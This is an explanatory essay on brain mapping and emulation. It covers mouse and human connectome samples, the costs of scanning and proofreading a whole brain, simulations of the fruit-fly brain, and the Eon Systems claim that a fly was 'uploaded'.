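In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said neuroscientists should not bother asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come close to providing this for part of a mouse's visual cortex, which processes what the animal sees. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how.

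The mouse had been genetically modified so that its excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, glowed when calcium rose inside them. Calcium rises when a neuron fires, so the glow is an indirect measure of activity. Over several days, the team showed the mouse film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns while it was on a treadmill with its head held still. They recorded about 76,000 neurons in 14 sessions, each with about 84 minutes of video. They also injected a dye to make the blood vessels visible and took a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue for later use.

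The mouse then travelled from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston to the Allen Institute, where researchers cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices over 12 days. They worked in shifts around the clock so that someone could stop the machine before it ruined several slices in a row. Five automated microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced 2 petabytes of data, nearly 20 times as much as for the female fly. Changing the knife partway through cutting split the sample in two. Teams at Princeton aligned and segmented each part separately, and proofreading so far has focused on the larger part.

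Next the team had to match the glowing cells in the recordings to neurons in the electron microscope images. Slicing and staining distort tissue, so the two sets of images did not line up. Experts first marked more than 2,900 landmarks recognisable in both, mostly cell bodies and places where blood vessels branch. A computer used these to warp one set onto the other with an average error of 3.8 micrometres, less than the width of a typical cell body. The experts then used this alignment to match 15,439 neurons by hand.

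For the remaining cells, the team tried two automatic methods, one based on the landmarks and the other only on the pattern of blood vessels. Each agreed with the experts' matches a little over 80 percent of the time. The two methods gave the same answer for about 29,600 neurons, and where they did, they agreed with the experts 89 percent of the time. Anyone fitting a model to these data therefore has to allow for some recordings being assigned to the wrong neuron.

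*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the combined data to test whether neurons that respond to the same things tend to connect. Neurons might connect simply because their branches happen to meet, so for each sending neuron the researchers compared the cells it connected to with cells whose branches came within 5 micrometres of its own without forming a synapse. To measure how similarly two neurons responded, they trained an artificial neural network to predict each cell's response to video, then tested it on clips the mouse had never seen.

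Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even across different layers or visual areas. This depended on what the neurons responded to, such as a particular pattern, and not on where in the field of view it appeared. Cells that received signals from the same neuron also responded more similarly to one another than this rule alone would predict.

A rule like this could help researchers fill in missing connections in a generic emulation. But it describes only a tendency and can't be used to determine whether two particular cells in a particular brain are connected. It also comes from one mouse and a small number of neurons. Ding and colleagues used 148 sending neurons with proofread wiring and recorded activity, and 4,811 cells that received signals from them.

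Proofreading of the MICrONS sample lags far behind the automatic reconstruction. The sample has about 120,000 neurons, according to the project's website, MICrONS Explorer, and software found 524 million synapses in it. Bae and colleagues report that 1,433 neurons, just over 1 percent, had proofread axons, the long branches that carry signals out of a neuron. Not all of those axons were traced to their ends. Release notes on the website describe further rounds of proofreading of about 250 cells each, and a June 2026 release added more.

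The difficulty in the mouse is almost the reverse of that in the fly. Automatic segmentation works well on the mouse's dendrites, which receive most signals, and 99 percent of the inputs it assigned to a neuron were correct. Axons are harder to trace because they are thinner and travel much farther. The longest excitatory axon that the team proofread runs for 18.9 millimetres, more than ten times the width of the sample.

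The sample is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain by volume. Many axons leave it and many others enter from outside, so even a perfect map would omit the sources of much of the sample's activity. A model built from the map would need invented input signals at its edges.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

The human sample is a similar size. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons removed it from her temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, to reach the diseased tissue beneath. The sample appeared normal under a light microscope, but the researchers could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it.

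Researchers preserved the tissue quickly and cut it into 5,019 slices. An electron microscope with 61 parallel beams imaged the slices, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. The sample spans all the layers of the cortex but is only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many of the neurons' branches are cut off at its sides.

Software found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the tissue. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that about 16,000 of the cells are neurons and most of the rest are glia, which support neurons. The most surprising finding was that a few axons form very strong connections, with as many as 50 synapses on the same neuron, while most connect only weakly to the neurons they reach. Nobody knows yet whether these strong connections are a normal feature of human brains, and tissue from one patient isn't enough to tell.

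The researchers proofread 104 of the neurons, about 0.7 percent, and used them to compare two versions of the automatic segmentation. The version that joined pieces more readily needed 238 corrections per neuron for breaks and 400 for false joins, while the more cautious version needed 504 and 257. The synapse detector also missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses and 35 percent of inhibitory ones. An emulation built directly from these data would have too little inhibition, which could easily make its activity unrealistic.

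At 1.05 cubic millimetres, the sample is about one-millionth of a whole brain. The table compares it with the other maps.

| Map | Neurons | Neurons proofread | Share of the animal's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | all | all |
| Female fly (FlyWire), 2024 | 139,255 | all | all |
| Male fly, 2026 | 166,691 | all | all, plus the nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva (*Fish Fire&Wire*), 2026 draft | about 140,000 | in progress | all |
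| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | about 120,000 | 1,433 with proofread axons | about 0.2 percent |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | about 16,000 | 104 | about 0.0001 percent |

### How much two flies differ

One good map of a species might be enough for a generic emulation if individuals are wired alike, but an upload has to capture what distinguishes one individual from others. Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared the FlyWire brain with the hemibrain, which came from a different female, to find out how well one fly's wiring represents another's.

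Only 53 percent of the connections between neuron types in the hemibrain also appeared in the FlyWire brain. But if two types shared more than ten synapses in one map, the connection appeared in another more than 90 percent of the time. Only 16 percent of connections were that strong, but they contained about 79 percent of all the synapses. Most of the difference between flies is therefore in the many weak connections.

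The strength of a shared connection can also vary a great deal between flies. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. If the number of synapses roughly indicates how strongly one cell affects another, the same pathway could matter much more in one fly than in another.

It is hard to tell how much of this variation is individuality. The left and right halves of the FlyWire brain, which came from one fly, shared only about 60 percent of their connections, not many more than two different flies did. Some of the variation must come from chance events as the brain develops, and some from errors in the maps. Schlegel and colleagues simulated missed and false synapses and found that about 65 percent of the variation in connection strength between the two halves fell within the range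 that such errors could produce, so they advise against treating differences of 30 percent or less as meaningful.

Errors in brain maps are a bigger problem for an upload than for a generic emulation. Researchers can recover what is typical of a species by comparing several flawed maps and keeping what they share. An upload has only one original to scan, and some of the faint differences that distinguish that brain from others may be no larger than the errors in the map. Even an upload of a fly would therefore need a more accurate map than any now available.

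The greatest known difference between the two females is in the mushroom body, which flies use to learn and remember smells. The FlyWire fly has about 2,600 Kenyon cells, the main neurons of this region, on each side of its brain, while the hemibrain fly has 1,917. Diet might explain part of the gap, since a shortage of protein during the larval stage can increase the number of one type of Kenyon cell. In the FlyWire fly, each cell of the most affected type sampled about six kinds of smell instead of nine, which kept the balance of excitation and inhibition similar. Because the wiring had adapted to the number of cells, a modeller could not turn one fly into the other just by adding or removing cells.

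The male fly's map also shows differences between the sexes. In the final version of the abstract, Berg and colleagues list 8,069 types of brain neuron that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in shape or wiring, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. The types that differ or occur only in males make up just under 5 percent of the male's brain neurons, but they connect so widely that, according to MRC LMB, 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently. Because so few flies have been mapped, some of these differences may be between individuals rather than between the sexes.

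Few researchers have tried to connect a map to one animal's habits. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map of another female's brain and nerve cord. Before dissecting her, the team let her walk through a Y-shaped maze for two hours, and she turned right in 70 percent of 582 choices. An upload of that fly should favour right turns too, while a generic emulation would probably have no such preference.

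## Scanning a whole human brain

Researchers have so far mapped about one-millionth of a human brain. Imaging the rest at the same resolution would take an enormous number of microscopes, or much faster ones, and correcting the neuron tracing by hand would take more people than any project could hire. Published cost estimates range from a few billion dollars to about $100 billion. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the microscopes, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

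### What electron microscopes would need

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, and a mouse brain, with its volume rounded up slightly to 500 cubic millimetres, contains 5 × 10¹⁷.

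The fastest scanning electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They peak at 3.6 billion voxels a second, but changing samples and downtime reduce the long-run average to between 100 and 200 million. At the higher figure, one microscope running day and night covers about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels a year:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain.

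Twenty microscopes could scan a brain of 500 cubic millimetres, about the size of a mouse's, in four years. A human brain, at 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times larger. Scanning it would produce 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels and take about 190,000 microscope-years, so even a ten-year project would require 19,000 microscopes. Only a handful of facilities worldwide own more than one or two such microscopes.

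The result depends heavily on voxel size, because doubling a voxel's width divides the number of voxels by eight. At 20 nanometres the figure for a human brain falls to about 24,000 microscope-years, but thin axons become harder to follow.

Estimates based on the speeds of real projects are higher. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), Collins, Huffman and Koene calculated that the microscope used for the human cortex sample would need 438 years to scan a mouse brain and just over a million to scan a human one. A newer Princeton design would need about 140 years for a mouse brain and about 333,000 for a human one if it reached its projected speed.

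Cutting the slices also takes time. By the same paper's estimate, 200 automatic slicing machines could cut up a mouse brain in under two days but would need more than 11 years for a human brain.

At one byte per voxel, the images of a human brain would fill 1.2 zettabytes (1.2 × 10²¹ bytes), and those of a mouse brain would fill half an exabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues give 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for the human brain, or twice that at two bytes per voxel. One estimate puts the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. At $11 a terabyte, the hard-disk price that Collins and colleagues use, storing one copy of the human brain images would cost about $13 billion.

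One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons. At that rate, the images of a human brain would take up about 10 exabytes, and the disks to hold them would cost about $100 million. The microscopes would have to compress the images as they took them, since nobody could afford to store the raw data first.

### Why researchers cannot scan a living brain

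All of these methods destroy the brain. Electrons pass through only very thin slices, or bounce back from just below a surface, so researchers have to cut or grind the tissue until they have exposed every part. Before that, they fix it with chemicals and soak it in heavy metals.

Methods for scanning a living brain fall far short of the necessary resolution. Living tissue scatters light, which limits images of single cells to the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a brain. Even without scattering, an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, roughly ten times the width of a synaptic cleft. Some chemicals make living tissue more transparent, but Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it physically infeasible to image every cell in a living mouse's brain, and a human brain is far thicker.

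Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can image the brain through the skull, but a voxel in a detailed scan of brain activity is about a millimetre wide, so one value covers thousands of cortical neurons and all their synapses. X-rays also penetrate thick tissue, but sharper images require higher doses, and the resulting radiation damage limits how finely researchers can image even dead samples.

A destructive scan either takes place after the person has died or kills them. If researchers later discover that they needed a chemical marker they had not stained for, they can no longer study the living brain. They can re-image slices collected on tape, but methods that grind away or dissolve each layer after imaging leave nothing to re-examine.

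### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue until its finest parts are big enough to see with a light microscope. Researchers soak fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which forms a mesh throughout the sample. They treat the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching, then add water. The gel swells in all directions and carries the tissue's proteins with it. After 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough to tell apart with a light microscope.

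*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* introduced LICONN, the first light-microscopy method to trace all the neurons in a piece of mammalian brain. The team expanded a sliver of mouse cortex about 16-fold and stained its proteins to show the outlines of the cells. The sliver was 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, or just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy after similar proofreading. Fluorescent labels also showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, which electron microscope images show only indirectly.

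The LICONN imaging took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so it would need about 390 years for a mouse brain and a little over 900,000 years for a human one. This is nearly five times slower than the best electron microscopes, although LICONN used a standard laboratory instrument.

Faster optics could shorten the scan, because the gel does not limit its speed. Light-sheet microscopes illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, and one of them, the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM, records voxels about 56 times faster than the LICONN team did. At that rate, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years instead of 900,000.

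However, ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its images are coarse. Collins and colleagues calculate that even after 24-fold expansion, each voxel would cover 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original tissue, which is probably too coarse to trace every neuron. A new lens should improve on this. The figure of 16,000 remains a target until someone builds a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's sharpness.

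The most promising method in Collins and colleagues' comparison uses a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. The microscope images the top layer, a sheet of ultraviolet light removes it, and the process repeats. Its developers expanded a mouse's olfactory bulb, the first brain region to process smell, twofold and imaged it in ten days, but some dendrites and synapses were too blurred to trace. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would solve this, and estimate that scanning a human brain would then take about 11,400 microscope-years. Two other light-sheet designs they compared would need 373,000 and 545,000.

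| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope, 10 nm voxels | 80 | 190,000 | Best long-run speed |
| Princeton electron microscope | 140 | 333,000 | Projected speed |
| LICONN | 390 | over 900,000 | Measured on 0.001 mm³ |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 7 | 16,000 | No such microscope yet |
| Dissolving gel, 4.5-fold expansion | 4.7 | 11,400 | Untested at this expansion |

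Handling the tissue may be as difficult as imaging it. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so laboratories would have to cut it into blocks before or after expanding it. Collins and colleagues found no reliable way to do either. A cut that destroys even a thin layer of tissue could break the axons that cross it.

### X-rays and image sharpening

SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, has reached a scanning speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 2.3 years to scan. The project aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, fine enough to map where cells are and where long fibres run but not to see synapses.

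Expanding the tissue first would make the X-ray images sharper, but a brain expanded 20-fold in each dimension has 8,000 times the volume, so the scan would take about 18,000 years instead of 2.3. SYNAPSE hopes to scan about twelve times faster, which would still take 1,500 years. No one has yet traced neurons in X-ray images of expanded tissue. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (Collins, 2026) reported the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue, but they show only cell bodies because the stain also stuck to much else in the sample.

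Another idea is to scan at low resolution and restore the detail with software. *ZoomSEM* (2026) trained a neural network to sharpen electron microscope images taken with pixels 16 times too large in each direction. Compared with real high-resolution images, the sharpened ones accurately showed synapses and the tiny packets of signalling chemicals inside them. Software traced neurons in the sharpened images almost as well as in the real ones. Scanning 256 times fewer pixels takes about 1/256 of the time, which would reduce 190,000 microscope-years to about 740.

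That calculation ignores overhead, which is large. The 91-beam microscopes have a peak speed 18 times their long-run average, so they may spend as little as one-eighteenth of their time scanning. In that case, speeding up only the scanning would barely shorten the project. Filling gaps with a network trained on many brains is also risky for uploads, because the network fills them with typical brain tissue, which may not match the person's own.

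### Proofreading

After imaging, people must proofread the reconstructed neurons. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes of proofreading per fly neuron, which agrees with the totals for whole flies. The 44 person-years that Berg and colleagues report for the male fly come to about 32 minutes per neuron, at 2,000 working hours a year.

Mammalian neurons take much longer to correct. Correcting just the local branches of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex and among the hardest to trace. In the human cortex sample, reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, but the sample was so thin that it contained only part of each cell. A complete human neuron would probably take far longer.

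| Brain | Hours per neuron | Neurons | Hours for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.5 | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| Mouse | up to 40 | 70 million | up to 2.8 billion |
| Human | at least 3.5 | 86 billion | at least 300 billion |

The last figure equals 150 million people working for a year. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British health charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. That estimate is an upper limit, because most neurons are easier to proofread than pyramidal cells. By September 2024 proofreaders had made over a million edits to the mouse sample, and it was still far from finished.

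Schons estimates that the cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen 165-fold in four decades, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on small animals. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. A complete map would cost around $1 billion if the full cost per neuron fell to $10 for a mouse or one cent for a human. At the current small-animal cost of $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion.

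PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in May 2025, generates many possible ways of joining the fragments of a neuron. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then evaluates whether each result has a plausible shape. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex, this made proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates, reaching about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

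If that rate applies per hour of a proofreader's time, as the comparison with earlier work implies, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 working years. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million working years. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the mouse brain would cost about $75 million and the human brain $180 billion. PATHFINDER may have made proofreading a mouse brain affordable, but a human brain would still require software whose output people hardly ever have to check.

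E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes its method, PRISM. Researchers give neurons extra genes so that each cell fills with a random combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. The team expands the tissue, stains it for the tags in several rounds, and feeds the resulting colours to the tracing software.

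A barcode lets software match two pieces of the same neuron even if the stretch between them is missing. Ordinary tracing has to follow a one-millimetre axon through about 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, and a single bad stretch can break the trace. E11 Bio (2025) estimated that PRISM produces more than 750 times as many distinguishable labels as earlier multicolour methods, which had a few hundred.

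Getting the barcode genes into the brain's cells may be harder than having enough barcodes. One of the better viruses for this, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the cells. As for the number of barcodes, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 25 tags would leave about 10 million of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons sharing a barcode with a cell they connect to, and their positions would help to tell many of these apart.

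Neurons also have to make the tags while they are alive, so a barcoded scan would require delivering genes to nearly every neuron before death. The method could not be used on a brain that was already preserved. Each additional round of staining requires imaging the tissue again, which multiplies the microscope-years needed.

In July 2026, after both of these advances, *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) still described proofreading as the dominant cost of the whole process. It offers an easy way to decide when to stop, because simple measures of a map's overall network settle towards stable values as proofreaders correct it. Stopping at that point could save a great deal of work on a generic brain, though an upload would probably need further correction.

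### What a mouse map would cost

Proofreading made up most of the cost in Wellcome's 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain. According to Payne's summary, imaging would cost $300 million over five years, aligning and tracing the images another $800 million over two years, and proofreading $7–21 billion over 7 to 15 years. Schons reports that the whole project could have taken up to 17 years.

Schons wrote in 2026 that a complete mouse map now looks possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Payne had already predicted a hundredfold fall in cost within five years, which would reduce Wellcome's total of $8–22 billion to $80–220 million, close to Schons's figure. Later in the essay, Schons is less optimistic, putting the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions" and further ones in the tens of millions.

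The $100 million figure seems to me too low unless almost everything works. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed and $10 an hour would use up three-quarters of it, so the plan needs either still better software or barcodes that work throughout a brain. It also depends on methods that have barely been tried beyond small laboratory samples. The LICONN sample was about one five-hundred-thousandth of a mouse brain. E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it images tenfold each year. At that rate, going from a sample of LICONN's size to a whole mouse brain would take almost six years.

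The largest public effort, BRAIN CONNECTS, is more cautious. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched it in 2023, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A thirtieth is about 17 cubic millimetres, roughly 17 times the volume of the MICrONS sample.

When the MICrONS results came out in 2025, a scientist quoted in the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* said that NIH was funding several projects to show over the next four years that mapping the whole brain was feasible. By then, researchers had imaged a centimetre-sized section of a mouse's hemisphere at the same resolution as MICrONS. The programme is still testing methods, and NIH's related work on human brains aims only to map single cells and where their axons go. In Britain, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology is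 also scaling up its work towards the mouse brain. Nobody has yet published a map of a whole mouse brain, and the 2026 results described here improve the methods but don't produce larger maps.

### What a human map would cost

The low cost estimates for scanning a human brain are based on fast light microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of an ExA-SPIM microscope at $175,000 to $250,000. Scanning a brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in one year would require 16,000 microscopes, at a total cost of $2.8–4 billion. The dissolving-gel method would need 11,400 microscopes at $300,000 each, for a similar total of $3.4 billion.

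Scanning with electron microscopes would cost much more. A project would need 38,000 of them if each ran for five years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $19–380 billion, and maintenance over the five years would cost about as much again. Light microscopes would cost less because each machine is far cheaper and the project would need about a twelfth as many microscope-years. Most of the gap between the estimates therefore depends on whether someone can build a light microscope that is both fast and sharp enough.

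Schons uses a different method to reach about $100 billion. He takes the cost of a first mouse map, assumes that software will have made proofreading almost free, and multiplies by 1,000. The estimate covers microscopes, storage and processing at current prices. The multiplier is a rough guess, since a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Elsewhere he puts the budget for an entire human emulation in the tens of billions, possibly off by a factor of ten, so the $100 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

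The estimates of a few billion dollars cover little besides the microscopes. They leave out the costs of preparing more than a million blocks of tissue, repeated staining, and developing the method on mice first. Neither these estimates nor the $100 billion one includes much proofreading, which would add about $180 billion to each at PATHFINDER's present speed.

Later maps should be cheaper because the microscopes would already exist. Schons expects each map to cost tens of billions of dollars, and every upload would incur that cost.

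## Running a fly's brain on a computer

Even with a complete map of a human brain, researchers would have to turn the map into a working model. They have got furthest with this in the fruit fly. Several groups now simulate every neuron in a fly's brain, and their models reproduce some of the animal's simple reactions. In March 2026 a company claimed to have uploaded a fly, based on one of these models.

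### From synapse counts to spikes

Before the full map existed, modellers simulated about 15 percent of the fly's neurons and estimated the connections from the cells' shapes and positions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) instead used the FlyWire map to build a model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

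It is a leaky integrate-and-fire model. Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back to a resting level when they stop. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and starts again. Two equations describe each neuron between spikes:

dv/dt = (V − v + g) / T, and dg/dt = −g / τ.

- v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, in millivolts (mV), and dv/dt is how fast it changes.
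- V is the resting voltage, −52 mV.
- g is the combined push from recent incoming spikes, also in mV.
- T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how fast the voltage responds and leaks.
- τ is 5 ms and sets how fast the push fades.

When v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it ignores all input for 2.2 ms. The spike takes 1.8 ms to reach the neurons it connects to, where it changes g by

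w = s × n × 0.275 mV.

Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons on the map, and s is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory or −1 if it is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues used software predictions of the chemical each neuron releases, treating neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.

Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps from 0 to 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms, the voltage rises in the next step by

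0.1 × (−52 + 52 + 27.5) / 20 ≈ 0.14 mV,

to about −51.86 mV. Over the same step g shrinks by 0.1/5, or 2 percent, to 26.95 mV. If the computer keeps repeating this calculation, the voltage climbs for about 9 ms, peaks near −47.7 mV and leaks away without reaching the threshold. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections have far fewer, so neurons in the model usually fire only when several others signal them within a few milliseconds.

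Shiu and colleagues took nearly all of these numbers from earlier recordings and models of flies. They chose the remaining one, the 0.275 mV that each synapse contributes, so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80 percent of its maximum firing. MN9 lifts the largest section of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

### What the "91 percent" measures

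To simulate a taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at a chosen average rate and recorded which other neurons responded. At a rate of 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. They had used MN9's response to sugar to set the strength of a synapse, so that response is weak evidence for the model. But the shuffled runs show that the response depends on the wiring.

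The predictions about other neurons were a harder test. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and activating eight of them made MN9 fire. The team then used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region in living, genetically modified flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and ten of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four lifted the proboscis.

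Researchers had wrongly suspected that taste cells labelled Ir94e attract flies to food, but in the model these cells reduced MN9's firing. Experiments confirmed that activating them makes flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar, though not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

Grooming was a more independent test, because Shiu and colleagues had not used it to set any of the model's parameters. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Activating these neurons in the model also activated the four types of brain neuron that experimenters had already linked to grooming. Two groups of touch neurons connect to one of those types, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group apparently also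 excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

The model's often-quoted accuracy of 91 percent is the share of its 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it weakens feeding. Most of the 164 came from the test with light, which makes the model look better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 neuron types in that test made the fly lift its proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 percent. That is still impressive for a model with one fitted number, but it doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce. Shiu and colleagues did not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

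Some of the errors occur because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore fails where the real brain works by releasing neurons from constant inhibition. Its results also depend on treating glutamate as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the test with light rose from 1 to 16 percent.

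### Training the unknown numbers

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to work out how those properties differ. They modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They combined the wiring from separate partial maps and repeated it across the field of view, so the model represents a typical fly rather than an individual.

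The map did not show how strong individual synapses were, how fast each neuron reacted, or what its resting voltage was. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left 734 numbers to estimate. Without the map, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 numbers by training the model the way engineers train AI. They fed video clips to its light-sensing cells, and a small second network used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Training adjusted the numbers until the estimates improved. Because they used no recordings of neurons in training, they could use all such recordings to test the result.

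Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did best on the task with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that respond to movement in particular directions. When they kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark but predicted preferences for direction poorly.

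Even the trained versions differed in how some neurons behaved. One type of T4 cell responds to upward movement in real flies. In some versions it preferred upward movement, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The versions with the upward preference did best on the task, but their average error was only 0.4 percent lower than that of the versions with the downward preference. Without recordings from the real cells, this difference would have been weak evidence for choosing between them.

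The method also requires researchers to know what a circuit does. Motion detection is easy to define and score, but a suitable task would be much harder to define for the circuits that store a fly's memories, and harder still for most of the human cortex.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video that combined both of these models with a simulated body. A virtual fly walked across sand towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Next to it, dots flickered in the shape of a fly's brain above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, wrote that no earlier whole-brain emulation had both sensed a virtual world and acted in it through a simulated body (ISPR, *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix*, 2026). A couple of days later the chief executive,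 Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that millions of people saw.

On 10 March the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints that researchers had based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 ms, in a loop with four parts:

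1. Events in the virtual world activated the matching sensory neurons. Sugar activated taste neurons, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues calculated the response for 15 ms.
3. Software read the activity of a few neurons that the team had picked by hand and turned it into commands. Two called DNa01 and DNa02 steered, oDN1 set the forward speed, neurons linked to the antennae started grooming, and MN9 started feeding.
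4. Controllers in the body carried out the commands for 15 ms, which changed what the fly sensed next.

Except for MN9, the hand-picked cells were among the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In a living fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn those signals into coordinated movements. Eon's model had no nerve cord, so the company instead used slightly modified versions of existing NeuroMechFly controllers, which had been trained to walk by imitating real flies.

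Eon Systems compared the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling its engine. The company said the model's limits included leaving out the effects of hunger, hormones and learning. The visual activity came from the model of Lappalainen and colleagues, and the company called it somewhat "decorative" because it barely influenced what the fly did. It warned that 15 ms might be too slow for some behaviours.

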